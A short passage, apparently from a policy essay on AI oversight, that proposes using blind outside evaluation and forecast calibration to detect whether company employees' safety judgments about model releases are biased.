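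Outside evaluators could help by judging the same test results before they learn the company's verdict. Employees and outsiders could also give probabilities for events that will soon be settled, such as whether independent testers will get past a model's safeguards within six months. If employees' probabilities were regularly too low while outsiders' probabilities for the same events were not, that would be much better evidence of bias than any single release decision. Employees might still be overconfident in their own work rather than influenced by their shares, but a regulator would have reason to adjust for the bias either way.
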